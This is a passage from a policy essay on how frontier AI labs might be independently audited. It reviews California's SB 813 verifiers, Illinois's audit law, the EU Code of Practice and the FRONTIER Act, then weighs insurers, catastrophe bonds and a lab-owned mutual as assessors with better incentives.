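SB 813 adds criteria for a higher grade of auditor, the independent verification organization, though companies don't have to use one. According to the text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the state must consider whether such an organization has any "operational or management dependence" on the party it assesses. An embedded team that works on a lab's laptops might struggle to meet this criterion. Verifiers must report changes in their sources of funding every year, but the law doesn't require them to disclose each lab's share,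 so heavy reliance on one or a few labs could stay hidden.

Illinois requires audits of frontier developers with revenue above $500 million. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the law, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July, as the first state law to require audits. The auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with the law, which includes following the safety framework that the company wrote for itself. The auditor must see all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, and the company must publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it.

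The state gets only the redacted report. DLA Piper (2026) points out that no Illinois agency has an explicit right to see the full report, although the company must keep a copy. A lab could therefore redact an embarrassing passage, and officials would have to judge the redaction without seeing the original text. The maximum fine of $3 million for repeated violations is also small for companies of this size. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill.

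The EU Code of Practice, which companies can voluntarily use to show they comply with the AI Act, asks them to appoint outside evaluators for models that could pose systemic risks. A company may skip outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if an early search, such as an open call lasting 20 working days, finds no one qualified. The second exception is understandable because there are so few assessors, but a lab could exploit it by offering terms that no qualified assessor would accept.

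The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verifiers, who would report to federal overseers. OpenAI backs the bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. MLex (2026) reported that federal legislation was still stalled in September.

### Why an insurer might want the truth

LawAI would replace the licensed verifier with an insurer. Labs would have to buy liability insurance, and the insurer would assess them, or hire someone else to, before setting a price. An insurer that relied on a report that understated a lab's risks would charge too little and lose money when something went wrong.

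Suppose an insurer covers a lab for losses of up to $500 million. If the true chance of a $500 million loss is 2% a year, the insurer will pay out an average of $10 million a year. If a softened report makes the chance look like 1%, the insurer will charge only enough to cover $5 million a year. A candid assessment is therefore worth up to $5 million a year to the insurer, more than the $3 million an assessment cost in the earlier fund example. Labs have no comparable reason to pay for unfavorable findings about themselves.

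An insurer that covers several labs would also benefit from safety work that no single lab wants to pay for. LawAI compares this to insuring a whole neighborhood, where the insurer gains more than any one homeowner from a measure that protects every house. The labs' insurer might pay for better tests and use them on all its clients.

An insurer, however, only needs the assessment to be accurate. It can respond to a dangerous lab by charging it a higher premium instead of making it safer, and it has no reason to publish what it learned. A law that relied on insurers would have to require publication separately.

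### Where insurance falls short

The largest losses are beyond any insurer's capital. In the example, the insurer pays $500 million whether an accident costs $600 million or $600 billion. It has no financial reason to investigate whether a $600 billion accident is possible, unless the answer affects how likely it is to pay at all. Labs have a similar incentive problem, because a company can't pay out more than it owns, and Lawfare notes that the victims absorb the rest. Even with insurance, there is still a limit to what will be paid. If labs and insurers also expect the government to step in after a catastrophe, as it often does, they have even less reason to worry about the worst cases.

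The insurance available so far is small compared with the damage a catastrophic AI incident could cause. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks. American state laws define a catastrophic AI incident as one that causes more than $1 billion in damage or kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, so the policy would run out well before damage reached $1 billion.

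Insurers also have few past losses to learn from and often can't assess their clients' current risks. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* argues that they don't know which models their clients run or whether the controls those clients claim to have actually exist. Insurance against hacking took about 20 years to mature, and insurers never built a way to verify their clients' security. An insurer covering an AI lab would need access to the lab's systems and skilled people to examine them, both of which outside assessors now lack.

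Competition could undermine the insurer's caution too. If five insurers estimate the risk and the lab picks the cheapest policy, it will probably end up with the insurer that most underestimated the danger. This resembles shopping for ratings, except that the careless insurer eventually pays for its mistake. That can take a long time. Before 2008, the insurance group AIG sold protection on mortgage CDOs. Although its own money was at stake, it collected the premiums and trusted the AAA ratings, and the US government had to commit about $182 billion to rescue it. Some AI policies may be riskier still, because specialist agencies often design and sell insurance for a commission while other companies bear the losses.

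In 2026 many insurers responded to these difficulties by avoiding the risk. New standard forms that let them exclude AI from ordinary business policies took effect in January, according to Insurance Business' *AI must be blocked until independently audited, says Anthropic chief*. Beazley, Chubb and Munich Re offer AI cover through Google Cloud, but such cover is still the exception, and it mainly protects businesses that use AI, whereas frontier assessors study risks from the labs' own models.

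AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes raising more money from capital markets through catastrophe bonds, whose investors earn high interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. These investors would want to know how likely the disaster is. However, the company that sponsors such a bond usually hires the firm that estimates the risk, so the bonds could recreate the issuer-pays conflict of interest.

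*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reviews cases in which insurers did and did not reduce harm. Trout thinks insurers have real potential to reduce harm from frontier AI, but only with help from the law, such as a carefully designed requirement that labs buy insurance for catastrophes. This requirement could encourage labs to form a mutual, an insurer that its customers own.

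American nuclear operators already share losses this way. They buy $500 million of private liability cover for each site, and if damages from an accident exceed that, all of them must contribute, up to a total of about $16 billion. Every operator therefore has reason to want the others inspected strictly, and an industry institute has done these inspections since 1979. It keeps its detailed findings confidential, so they give the public little direct assurance.

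A mutual for AI labs would give each lab the same interest in its rivals' safety. The labs would own the body that assessed them, as with a fund they controlled, but a lenient assessment would cost the other members money. Secrecy would be the harder problem, because a lab would be opening its most valuable systems to an insurer that its rivals partly owned, whereas nuclear operators seldom compete for the same customers. The mutual would need outside assessors whose raw evidence the members could not see.
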